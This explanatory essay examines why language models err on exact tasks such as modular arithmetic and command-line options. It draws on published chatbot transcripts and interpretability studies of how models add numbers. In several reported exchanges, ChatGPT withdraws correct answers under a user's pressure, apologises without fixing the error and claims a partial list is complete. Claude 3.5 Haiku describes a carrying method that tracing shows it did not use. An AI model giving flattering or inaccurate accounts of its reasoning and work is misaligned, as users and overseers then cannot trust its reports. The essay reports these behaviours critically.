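# Why large language models mislead on exact tasks such as modular arithmetic and command-line syntax while sounding fluent

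## What an exact question asks of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. An exact task is one where a rule or specification fixes the right answer, such as finding the remainder of 100 divided by 7 or the switch that makes a search command look inside subfolders. One wrong symbol usually makes the answer wrong. Chatbots built on language models get a great many exact tasks right, but their wrong answers tend to be written in the same fluent, assured prose as their right ones. A reader who could not have done the task alone therefore has little basis for telling which answers are wrong.

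Calling such an answer misleading describes its effect on the reader and does not imply that the program meant to deceive anyone. A railway timetable with a misprinted departure time misleads passengers in the same sense. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) warn that words like "guess", "think" and "deceive" come from talk about people, and they ask students to treat them as "merely a convenient shorthand" when describing a model.

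General incompetence does not explain the slips either. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it in its blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). As Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-rithmetic*, people learn arithmetic before the higher mathematics that rests on it, so anyone who can do higher mathematics can be trusted with arithmetic. That ordering fails for language models. Understanding why it might requires a rough idea of how a model gets from question to answer.

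### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes a question, software splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word, or a group of one to three digits. Most common English words are one token each, but other text is split more finely. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5's software splits a string of digits into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7.

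Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, often many hundreds of them. Training sets the numbers in the vector for "100", just as it does for "roses" or "the". They do not represent the quantity one hundred in a form that a calculator could use, but the model has to use them for anything it does with quantities.

The vectors pass through a fixed stack of neural network layers, which produces a probability for each possible next token. One such run, from input to probabilities, is called a forward pass. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the input is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software then either picks the most probable token or samples, which means drawing at random so that a token with probability 0.44 comes up about 44 times in a hundred. A setting called temperature changes how often sampling picks less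 probable tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, the whole procedure gives the answer this probability:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₖ | x) = p(t₁ | x) × p(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × p(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

The formula has no term for truth, so a model produces right and wrong answers by the same steps, and a right answer is likely only if the right tokens have high probability. If a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 and the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the user will see some other token about one time in ten, and it will look no more doubtful than the correct one would have. The formula also shows why an error can spread. Each token depends on the ones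 before it, so once a wrong digit is in the text, the model generates any explanation that follows as a continuation of text containing that digit.

The probabilities come from training, which begins with next-token prediction on a very large body of text. The network assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the training program compares them with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's internal values, called weights, to make that token slightly more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Jurafsky and Martin's examples of what a model can learn this way include "The square root of 4 is" followed by "2", and "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" followed by "flowers". The penalty has the same form in both cases, even though "blossoms" would also fit the second sentence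 and only 2 is correct in the first (by convention, the radical sign excludes −2).

After this stage, a model continues text without necessarily answering anything. Told to translate "The small dog" into French, an early GPT model produced "The small dog crossed the road." Post-training, which is all the training after the first stage on raw text, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which trains the model to predict the next token in instructions paired with good responses. In the next step, preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable. The preferred response can be false. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, on whether ketchup is a smoothie, the preferred response asserts that in the United States all processed foods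 sold in bottles are called smoothies.

A further stage of training gives the model problems, typically in mathematics, whose answers a program can check, and rewards it for responses that pass. Exact tasks leave the least room for error of anything a user can ask, but they are also the easiest for a trainer to grade.

### Answering at once, writing steps, calling a tool

A chatbot can get the answer to 100 mod 7 in different ways, and the user cannot always see which one it used. If the reply begins with the answer, the model has to work it out in a single forward pass, because it picks the digit from the probabilities it computes right after the question. That pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

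The model may instead write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. It might produce "14 × 7 = 98", then "100 − 98 =", and then "2". Each token of this working adds a forward pass, and the result of each step stays in the text for later passes to use, so only a small subtraction remains when the model writes the answer. Users once had to elicit such steps by including worked examples in the prompt, but Jurafsky and Martin note that developers now train models to write them by default.

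In the third route, the model hands the calculation to another program. It writes a request in an agreed form, such as the Python expression `100 % 7`. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues predicting from there. The model still writes the request by next-token prediction, but the other program does the division.

An experiment by Bie and colleagues shows how much it matters how a model produces its answer. They gave leading models of the time pairs of numbers to add, with a hundred pairs at each length from one digit to a hundred, and told them to write just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell significantly below 100% for every model except the version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could execute code, which usually ran a short Python script. Even that version made some mistakes, when it did not use the tool or copied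 the tool's answer wrongly. The question "can this model add?" is therefore incomplete until we know how the model produces its answer.

### A remainder

The remainder a mod n is what is left when one divides a by n, and it is always a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The University of Washington's *Modular Arithmetic*, a course sheet, gives the theorem behind the definition: for any whole number a and any positive whole number d there are unique whole numbers q and r such that

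a = dq + r, with 0 ≤ r < d.

For 100 and 7, q is 14 and r is 2, since 100 = 7 × 14 + 2, so a hundred days after a Monday is a Wednesday. The uniqueness of q and r is the important part of the theorem, because it means that only one of the seven possible remainders on division by 7 is correct.

Mathematicians also write 100 ≡ 2 (mod 7), read "100 is congruent to 2 modulo 7". A congruence a ≡ b (mod n) means that n divides a − b, and here 100 − 2 = 98 = 14 × 7. A number can be congruent to 100 modulo 7 without being the remainder. For example, 100 ≡ 9 (mod 7), because 100 − 9 = 91 = 13 × 7, but 9 is too big to be a remainder on division by 7. Two numbers are congruent modulo n exactly when they leave the same remainder on division by n, a fact that Meyer (2015), in *Congruences*, calls the Remainder Lemma.

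A number's remainder modulo 10 is its last digit. Meyer asks why 66666663 ≡ 788253 (mod 10), and it holds because both numbers end in 3, so their difference ends in 0. To find a remainder modulo 7, a reader or a program has to get every digit right. Dividing 100 by 7 leaves 2, while 101 leaves 3, 110 leaves 5 and 200 leaves 4, so raising any one of the three digits by one changes the answer.

### A command

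The other running example is the command line, where a user types an instruction to the computer as text. The program grep, which comes with practically every Linux and Mac machine, prints the lines of a file that match a pattern. A typical use looks like this:

`grep -rn --include='*.py' pattern dir`

| Part | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `grep` | program | searches text for matching lines |
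| `-r` | short option | reads all files under a folder, including its subfolders |
| `-n` | short option, grouped with `-r` | puts the line number before each result |
| `--include='*.py'` | long option with a value | restricts the search to files whose names end in .py |
| `pattern` | operand | the text to look for |
| `dir` | operand | the folder to look in |

An option, historically also called a flag, is a switch that changes what a command does. The arguments after the options are operands. Both terms come from the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems (The Open Group, 2013), which also recommends that programs accept several short options behind one hyphen, so `-rn` means `-r -n`. The GNU project, the source of the grep that most Linux systems use, later added long options with two hyphens. The quotation marks around `*.py` keep the command interpreter from expanding the asterisk before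 grep receives it. Swapping the operands would make grep look for the text "dir" in a file or directory named "pattern".

A chatbot can suggest a command option that is valid but does the wrong thing. According to the Linux manual page *grep(1)*, `-l` lists the files that contain a match and `-L` lists the files that don't. Someone who wants every file lacking a copyright notice but gets `-l` from a chatbot will receive the opposite list, with no error message. The difference between `-r` and `-R` is subtler, since `-R` follows every symbolic link (a pointer to a file or folder kept elsewhere) while `-r` follows only those named on the command line. On many folders the two give identical results, which makes a wrong choice hard to notice. An invented option does less harm in one respect, because the current standard from The Open Group (2024) requires standard programs that meet an option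 they don't recognise to print an error message and exit with a failure status.

Ordinary prose allows far more variation. Jurafsky and Martin remark that a translation could share no tokens with a reference translation and still be excellent. But a command-line option can differ from the right one only in capitalization and do the reverse of what the user wanted. Exact syntax has a few exceptions. According to the GNU C Library's *Argument Syntax*, users can shorten a long option as long as the abbreviation is unique, so grep accepts `--recurs` for `--recursive`. This leniency is part of the specification, though, and users can't count on it for a misspelling that merely looks close.

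### What follows from a rule, and what has to be remembered

So far the remainder and the option name look like the same sort of trouble. They differ in where the right answer comes from.

The remainder in a division problem follows from a rule. No text could list the answers to every division problem, because there are infinitely many, but anyone who knows the rule can work out a new case and check the result without looking anything up. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes formal reasoning as the "explicit, rule-based manipulation of symbols", and division fits that description.

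An option name is an arbitrary convention. Nothing about searching subfolders requires the letter r, so one can't deduce it and has to remember it or look it up. The same option can also mean different things in different programs. In grep, `-f` introduces a file of patterns, but in the programs that copy, move and delete files it means "force". *Command-Line Options*, a chapter in a guide to the Bash command interpreter, calls it dangerous to assume that an option behaves in a standard way. The right answer can even depend on the machine. The manual for GNU's *grep* (2023) warns that long option names are always GNU extensions, and that the grep on Solaris 10, another Unix system, lacks the `-q` option that silences output.

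Most real commands require both remembering facts and applying rules. A grep user has to remember that `-r` means recursion and `-n` means line numbers, but can then work out from a rule about grouping that `-nr` does the same as `-rn`. Mistakes can happen when someone tries to work out a name that has to be remembered. A person who had forgotten how to make grep search subfolders might reasonably try `--recurse`. That option does not exist, although the word is sensible English and grep accepts it as a value in `--directories=recurse`.

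## Recorded conversations in which chatbots got exact questions wrong

Several people have published conversations in which a chatbot got an exact question wrong, with enough detail for a reader to check the answer by hand. They published these conversations because something went wrong, so readers can't use them to estimate how often chatbots fail. But a transcript includes the text around the mistake, and the right answer, or everything needed to find it, is often only a line or two away.

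### Whether 15 is prime, and whether it is odd

Vipul Naik's *To err is neural* reproduces two sessions with ChatGPT from 21 and 22 December 2022. Naik asked whether the product of two prime numbers is always prime. ChatGPT correctly answered no, explained that a prime has no divisors other than 1 and itself, and gave 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 × 7 = 35 as products that are not prime. It then said that such a product can also be prime, and gave 3 × 5 = 15 and 7 × 11 = 77 as examples. Seeing the error takes no calculation, because 3 × 5 must be divisible by 3.

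Naik also asked ChatGPT for a polynomial whose coefficients are not all whole numbers but whose value is a whole number whenever x is. ChatGPT proposed 2x² + (3/2)x + 1 and tested it at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 1 it wrote that the value was 5/2, "which is not an integer", but a few lines later it concluded that the polynomial always takes integer values. (The correct value is 2 + 3/2 + 1 = 9/2, which is not an integer either.) Naik gives a correct example, x²/2 − x/2, which equals x(x − 1)/2 and is always a whole number because one of two consecutive whole numbers is even.

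The exchange closest to a remainder problem was about whether 15 is odd, which amounts to asking for 15 mod 2. ChatGPT answered "No". It then correctly stated that an odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, and that 15 divided by 2 is 7 with a remainder of 1, but it gave this remainder as the reason 15 is even. The order of the text may matter, because ChatGPT wrote "No" before any division, and the rest of the answer had to continue from there.

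Naik next asked for the odd numbers between 1 and 20, and ChatGPT included 15. When Naik pointed out the conflict, ChatGPT apologized, listed 15 among the odd numbers again, and ended by calling it even. It changed its answer only after Naik said outright that 15 is odd. But ChatGPT did not always agree with Naik. It kept to the right answer when Naik later claimed to now believe that 15 is even, and it also rejected a request to explain why 16 is odd.

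ChatGPT's apologies did not reliably indicate that it had corrected a mistake. A Sophie Germain prime is a prime p for which 2p + 1 is also prime, so 41 is one, because 2 × 41 + 1 = 83 is prime. ChatGPT at first reversed the definition. After Naik objected, it stated the definition correctly but then denied five times in a row that 41 satisfies it, apologizing each time. It was still testing whether 41 equals 2p + 1 for some prime p. Naik finally got the right answer by asking for the value of 2 × 41 + 1 and then whether 83 is prime.

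These logs are old, and a current model is unlikely to answer that 15 is even. Later mistakes tend to be smaller and harder to notice.

### One unit out in a decryption

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on cryptography in *AICrypto*, partly with 135 multiple-choice questions. One question gives an encrypted number, 44, and asks for the original. The options include 13, 22, 41 and "None of the above". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose "None of the above", but the right answer is 22.

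The question uses RSA, an encryption method that consists almost entirely of taking remainders. The recipient picks two primes, here 11 and 17, and publishes their product, 187, together with an exponent, here 7. A sender encrypts a number m as m⁷ mod 187. To decrypt, the recipient raises the encrypted number to a secret power d, chosen so that 7 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (11 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 160, and takes the result mod 187. Since 7 × 23 = 161, d is 23, and the encrypted number 44 decrypts to 44²³ mod 187.

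The usual way to find 44²³ mod 187 without writing out 44²³ in full is to square repeatedly, keeping only the remainder each time, and then multiply together the remainders for 44¹⁶, 44⁴, 44² and 44, because 16 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 23. GPT-4.1 wrote that 44² mod 187 is 65, but 44² = 1936 = 10 × 187 + 66, so the remainder is 66. The table shows the results of using each number in the method, assuming every later step is right.

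| Remainder on division by 187 | Starting from 66 (correct) | Starting from 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 44² | 66 | 65 |
| 44⁴ | 55 | 111 |
| 44⁸ | 33 | 166 |
| 44¹⁶ | 154 | 67 |
| 44²³ | **22** | **66** |

Writing 65 instead of 66 would hardly matter in an estimate of a distance or a cost, but here a single squaring turns that difference of 1 into a difference of 56. Anyone who trusted the result in the last column would have to reject the correct option, and could then reach "None of the above" without making another mistake.

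A quick check shows that 65 is wrong. Both 44 and 187 are multiples of 11, so the remainder when 44² is divided by 187 must also be a multiple of 11, which 66 is and 65 is not. The same test rules out 13 and 41 as answers to the whole question. But a reader has to think of the test, because 65 is less than 187 and so looks like a possible remainder. An answer of 59 to 1025 mod 57 can be rejected at a glance, because 59 is larger than 57.

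Like GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 44² mod 187 wrong. Claude and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 also failed a different question that required a modular multiplication. The researchers prompted the models to analyse each question before answering, so GPT-4.1 made its mistake while writing out its working. They gave it no calculator because they considered the calculations too simple to need one.

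Unlike most published failures, this one comes with scores. The weakest of the 17 models answered 84.4% of the 135 multiple-choice questions correctly. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, missed three, while the best of three doctoral students in cryptography, who had a textbook and a calculator, missed eight. The wrong remainder therefore appeared among mostly correct answers. But Wang and colleagues designed these questions mainly to test knowledge of concepts, and the scores don't measure how often the models get a remainder wrong.

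### A list that was right as far as it went

The computer scientist William Gasarch ran into a different sort of mistake, which he describes in the blog post *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026). The puzzle asks for digits A, B, C, D and E, with A not zero and repeats allowed, such that

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320,

where ABCDE means the five-digit number with those digits. Gasarch solved it by hand and then asked ChatGPT for all the solutions, together with a demonstration that there are no others. ChatGPT gave five and declared the list complete. There are seven.

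All five solutions were correct, so substituting them into the equation would not reveal ChatGPT's mistake, which was claiming that the list was complete. ChatGPT had sensibly reduced the equation to 2000A + 400B + 60C + 8D + E = 4064. With A = 2 and B = C = 0, this leaves 8D + E = 64. ChatGPT found only D = 8, E = 0, but D = 7, E = 8 also works, since 56 + 8 = 64. The same leftover equation appears when A = 1, B = 5 and C = 0, so ChatGPT missed two solutions, 20078 and 15078.

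A better-organised search makes the missing solutions easy to notice. In *ABCDE Problem*, Gasarch works from the right-hand column and uses congruences modulo 10. Five copies of E must add up to a number ending in 0, so E is even. If E is 2 or 6, the carry into the next column is odd. That column must add up to a number ending in 2, which is impossible with four copies of D and an odd carry. E must therefore be 0, 4 or 8. Both missing solutions have E = 8, and ChatGPT's list had none with that value.

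Gasarch then told ChatGPT that it had left out 15078 and 20080, although 20080 was already on the list. ChatGPT accepted both complaints, ran a program that tried every combination, and returned all seven solutions, including the one that Gasarch had deliberately not mentioned. It had apparently been able to run such a program from the start. In its apology, ChatGPT identified the equation where its search went wrong, but its only explanation was that it had accidentally missed some combinations, which just restates the error.

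This tells us little about ChatGPT in general, because the version and settings seem to have mattered. Gasarch had used the free version some months before posting in February 2026, and suspects that it was GPT-5.1. A commenter reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, which generates working before it answers, got the puzzle right. Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow tried the puzzle on a paid version, which wrote a program and found all seven solutions. It also succeeded when Fortnow asked for a solution by logic. Fortnow remarked that one probably shouldn't wait three months before posting about what ChatGPT can't do. These were not controlled comparisons, because the model, settings and use of tools all varied. Another commenter suggested that a solution might have reached the web in the meantime.

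People miss cases too, and one reader admitted to missing the solutions with E = 0. Gasarch thinks a student who handed in ChatGPT's answer would deserve lots of partial credit, but that it is right to judge ChatGPT more harshly.

### The right kind of rule, attached to the wrong thing

The mathematician George Grätzer (2026) collects six misleading answers from ChatGPT in *Ask What ChatGPT Can do for Math. III*, an article in the newsletter of the Canadian Mathematical Society. He recommends ChatGPT for mathematical research and writing, provided that the user checks everything. The exchanges are useful because he explains each mistake, but they can't serve as evidence about a particular model because he doesn't give the model version, date or settings for any of them.

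Most of them concern lattices. A lattice, in this sense, is a collection of elements in which some lie below others, and in which any two elements x and y have a lowest element above both, written x ∨ y, and a highest element below both, written x ∧ y. Some lattices are called modular. The word has nothing to do with modular arithmetic here. It means that whenever x lies below z,

x ∨ (y ∧ z) = (x ∨ y) ∧ z.

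Grätzer asked for a standard example of a lattice that is modular but not distributive (distributivity is a stronger law, like the one that lets us multiply out brackets). ChatGPT named the pentagon, N₅, which is the standard example of a lattice that is not modular. It did describe the pentagon correctly. N₅ has a bottom element 0, a top element 1, an element a below an element c on one side, and b by itself on the other. If we substitute a, b and c for x, y and z in the modular law, the left side is a ∨ 0 = a and the right side is 1 ∧ c = c, which are different elements.

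The justification makes the answer persuasive. According to ChatGPT, N₅ is modular because it contains no copy of M₃, another well-known five-element lattice. Mathematicians do classify lattices by whether they contain copies of these two, so the argument has a plausible form. But a lattice is modular only if it contains no copy of N₅, so N₅ itself cannot be modular. M₃ would have been a correct answer to Grätzer's question. As with Naik's odd number that left a remainder of 1, the reply contained nearly everything a reader needed to refute it.

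In two more of Grätzer's examples, which are nearly the same, ChatGPT gave a faulty proof of a true theorem. He asked it to prove that a certain condition on a finite lattice makes the lattice distributive. The proof split an element x into parts a₁ ∨ … ∨ aₙ and then treated (a₁ ∨ … ∨ aₙ) ∧ t as equal to (a₁ ∧ t) ∨ … ∨ (aₙ ∧ t). That step is already a form of distributivity, so the argument is circular. A reader who only looked up the theorem would find that it holds and might accept the proof for that reason.

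In one exchange about syntax, the typesetting program LaTeX had stopped because an environment called "example" was undefined, and ChatGPT advised loading a package with `\usepackage{example}`. According to Grätzer, no standard package defines this environment, so the user has to define it or use an existing one. The suggestion has the same form as many valid LaTeX commands, much as an invented command option resembles real ones.

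### Three charges of faulty logic, one of which holds up

*Confidently Wrong about Elementary Logic* (JSO, 2026), a draft note from York University in Canada, contains a more recent transcript. On 16 July 2026 JSO questioned the latest paid version of ChatGPT about a disjunctive syllogism, an argument of the form "P or Q; not P; therefore Q". P was "there is nothing" and Q was "there is something". ChatGPT treated the form as valid throughout, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be too. JSO nevertheless accuses it of three logical errors, and some of these accusations are more convincing than others.

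The first charge is that ChatGPT failed to recognise P and Q as contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them must be true. It had accepted the conclusion "provided P and Q are exact contradictories", and when JSO pressed the point, it confirmed in its next reply that they are. This looks more like excess caution than a mistake in logic. The proviso was also relevant, since JSO's own defence of the premise "P or Q" depends on it. Yet after a few more questions, ChatGPT called the proviso a reasoning error.

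The second charge concerns the formula ∃x(x = x), which ChatGPT gave as a translation of "there is something". It means "there is at least one x that is identical to itself" and is a standard way to write that something exists. JSO told ChatGPT that it was a law of identity instead, but the law of identity is that everything is identical to itself, and ∃ means only "there is at least one".

JSO does have a fair point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014), standard logic requires the domain, the collection of things under discussion, to contain at least one member. The formula is then automatically true, so it is little help in discussing whether there might have been nothing. The same encyclopedia's *Nothingness* says this bothers logicians who want logic to stay neutral about what exists. Some of them allow an empty domain, which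 makes the formula false when the domain is empty and true otherwise, as "there is something" should be. ChatGPT could have said which kind of logic it was using, but the translation was defensible, and JSO concedes in a footnote that the status of empty domains is disputed.

ChatGPT replied "Correct", wrote that it had conflated two different things, and explained in the same message that the formula does assert the existence of at least one object. JSO doesn't mention a more obvious error. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote Q as just "∃x", which isn't a formula because nothing follows the quantifier.

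The third charge is the one that holds up. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Asked whether this one was sound, ChatGPT answered yes, and gave the good reason that the argument itself is something, so it can't be the case that there is nothing. Asked to answer yes or no, it switched to no, on the ground that nobody had independently demonstrated the second premise. But a premise can be true without anyone having demonstrated it. Two questions later ChatGPT went back to yes, having learned nothing new in between. (JSO isn't entirely consistent here either. The note first defines soundness by true premises and later by "justified true premises", which brings back the confusion that it finds in ChatGPT.)

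By the end, ChatGPT had agreed that it had made three logical mistakes. Only one, about soundness, was a real error. The other two were a reasonable caveat and a usable formula, and ChatGPT withdrew them just as readily. Researchers have also studied this tendency in controlled experiments. Someone who didn't already know some logic couldn't tell from the replies which retraction was deserved.

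## How a model finds a sum or a remainder without writing steps

A model that must answer "36 + 59 =" with only a number has one forward pass to find it. It can't write down the carried one and come back to it, yet models nearly always get small sums right. In the past few years, several research groups have looked inside models to see how. Their findings explain addition fairly well and remainders less well, but they suggest why a remainder can come out slightly wrong, as when GPT-4.1 wrote 65 instead of 66 in the decryption problem.

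### What happens in one pass

Many models have to produce the whole answer in a single pass. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so they produce "95" or "578" in one pass.

Each layer of the model adds something to a token's vector. Within a layer, attention copies information from one token's position to another's, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. The MLP contains thousands of neurons, each producing a large number when the vector fits a particular pattern. In a sum, attention brings information about both numbers to the last position, usually the equals sign, and MLPs in the later layers turn it into an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) located this step in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 by training probes, which are small classifiers,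 to read the answer from the model's internal vectors. The probes succeeded only at the last position, and only from about the middle layer onwards.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the outputs of the model's components and check whether its answer changes. In patching, they run the model on one problem, say 21 + 17, and save the output of one component. Then they run the model on 226 − 68 with the saved output in place of the real one. If the answer shifts towards 38, that component affects the answer. They can also knock out neurons by setting their outputs to zero or to an average value.

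### Numbers as points on a circle

A clock face already does modular arithmetic. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the hand passes twelve and starts again. To put whole numbers on a circle of period T, we give the number a the point

(cos 2πa/T, sin 2πa/T),

which lies a/T of a full turn from the start. Numbers that are T apart land on the same point, so the circle keeps a number's remainder on division by T and loses everything else. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 586 all sit at 216 degrees.

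Adding numbers then becomes adding angles. If α = 2πa/T and β = 2πb/T, school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

A network that has the coordinates of a and b can therefore compute the point for a + b with a few multiplications and additions, without working out how many times T goes into the total. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with 55 + 71 modulo 113, in a small network trained only on modular addition. If you take 55 steps round the circle and then 71 more, you end at 13, which is 126 − 113.

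Models trained on ordinary text also have circles like these, but for particular periods. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found strong components with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the vectors that GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, uses for number tokens. Researchers call these Fourier features, after the mathematician who showed how to build complicated curves out of simple waves.

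These periods suit numbers in base ten because the last digit determines whether a number is even and what remainder it leaves when divided by 5 or 10, and the last two digits determine its remainder when divided by 100. No fixed number of final digits determines the remainder when dividing by 7 or 57.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at the same periods, 2, 5 and 10, in every text-trained system they examined, from simple word vectors that predate today's models to large recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. The peaks also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write 20 and 150 more often than 19 and 151.

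A peak alone doesn't show that a network can use the remainder. Fu and colleagues trained different kinds of network on the same text and then tried to read each number's remainder modulo 10 from its vector. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer, the design behind most current language models, scored 85. An older design, the LSTM, had a larger peak at period 10 but scored no better than chance. Existing models with 124 million to 671 billion weights scored almost perfectly on this test for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10.

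### Rough size and last digit

To see what a model does with these features, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then looked at which answers each layer was promoting for "Put together 15 and 93". Some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of every even number, or of every number ending in 8. In simplified form, the score of a possible answer n is a sum of waves that all peak at the right answer:

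score(n) = Σ A_T cos(2π(n − 108)/T)

There is one term for each period T, and A_T is its strength. A term with a very long period makes a broad hump around 108, so it is almost as high at 107 as at 108. The term with period 2 peaks at 106, 108 and 110 but not at the odd numbers between them, and the term with period 10 peaks at 98, 108 and 118. Only 108 is at a peak of every term. In the actual model, the five strongest terms were enough to identify 108.

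The model's errors depended on which kind of wave the researchers removed. Without the long periods in its MLP layers, the model got 36% of sums right, and its answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the correct last digit. When the researchers removed the short periods from the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. They could not examine the internals of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but every error those models made on such sums was a multiple of 10, as expected if the models found the last digit reliably and sometimes misjudged the size.

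The circles come from the earlier training on text. A smaller GPT-2 trained on addition from scratch got 54% of test sums right. When Zhou and colleagues gave it number vectors from a text-trained model and trained everything else from scratch, it got 100% right in all five runs.

Researchers at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number feed into one that represents "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The correct sum is 95, but this path only has to be roughly right.

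The other path finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate an entry in what amounts to a memorised addition table, and that entry promotes answers ending in 5. The nearby numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105. Since 95 is the closest to 92, the two paths together give 95. (Asked how it had got there, Haiku described carrying the one, which is not what the tracing showed.)

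The Anthropic researchers tested this account by suppressing parts of the process it describes. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the account can't be complete.

The same table entry was also active in text with no explicit sum. In one example, the model had to predict the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, which again adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 to get one ending in 5.

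### The helix and the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, put size and circles into one formula. In three models with 6 to 8 billion weights, they described the vector for a number a as a fixed matrix C applied to the list

B(a) = (a, cos 2πa/2, sin 2πa/2, cos 2πa/5, sin 2πa/5, cos 2πa/10, sin 2πa/10, cos 2πa/100, sin 2πa/100).

The list consists of the number itself and its coordinates on four circles. A point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. Their name for adding by rotation is the "Clock" algorithm. For 36 + 59, the four circles give the following:

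| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° = 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | ends in 95 |

The bottom row alone would be enough only if it were perfectly precise. Neighbouring numbers are just 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, so a small inaccuracy could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of period 10 they are 36 degrees apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles because their representation of plain size is noisy, much as people prefer decimal digits to a slide rule.

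"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" looks most closely at GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices that represent a and b, the two numbers being added, to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs use it to score the possible answers.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers replaced its actual vector for a number with the one their helix formula gives. This recovered most of the actual vector's effect on the score of the right answer. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order did not. But the researchers could not find where the model combines the two helices, so its use of the trigonometric identities above remains a hypothesis. The evidence that the answer depends on the helix for a + b was also weaker in Llama than in the other two models.

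### Separate digits, or a bag of rules

The circles don't show which neurons compute which part of the answer. In *Modular Arithmetic: Language Models Solve Math Digit by Digit*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of neurons that each handle one digit of the answer. ("Modular" in their title means built from separate parts.) They gave models 347 + 231, which is 578, and replaced the outputs of the group for the units digit with its outputs from 261 + 512, which is 773. If that group controls only the units digit, the answer should become 573.

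In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, swapping the units group turned the answer into the intended mixture in 51% of additions, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. All three rates were lower in the 70-billion-weight version, between 15% and 33.5%. When a swap changed the probabilities, it mostly raised that of the intended mixture and left other combinations alone. So the groups affect separate digits, but they aren't the only things that affect them.

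These problems involved no carrying. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues swapped in the outputs for the units digit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The model tended to change the last digit without adding the carried 1 to the tens column, so it answered 572 more often than 582. Some other part of the network apparently handles carries, which cause more trouble as numbers get longer.

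Nikankin and colleagues describe a loose collection of rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics". When a model computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to simple properties of the problem, such as the first number being even. Each neuron slightly changes the scores of some answers, and 158 scores highest because many neurons favour it. The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one recognisable rule. Disabling all the neurons for a single rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, so the remaining rules were often enough to produce the right answer.

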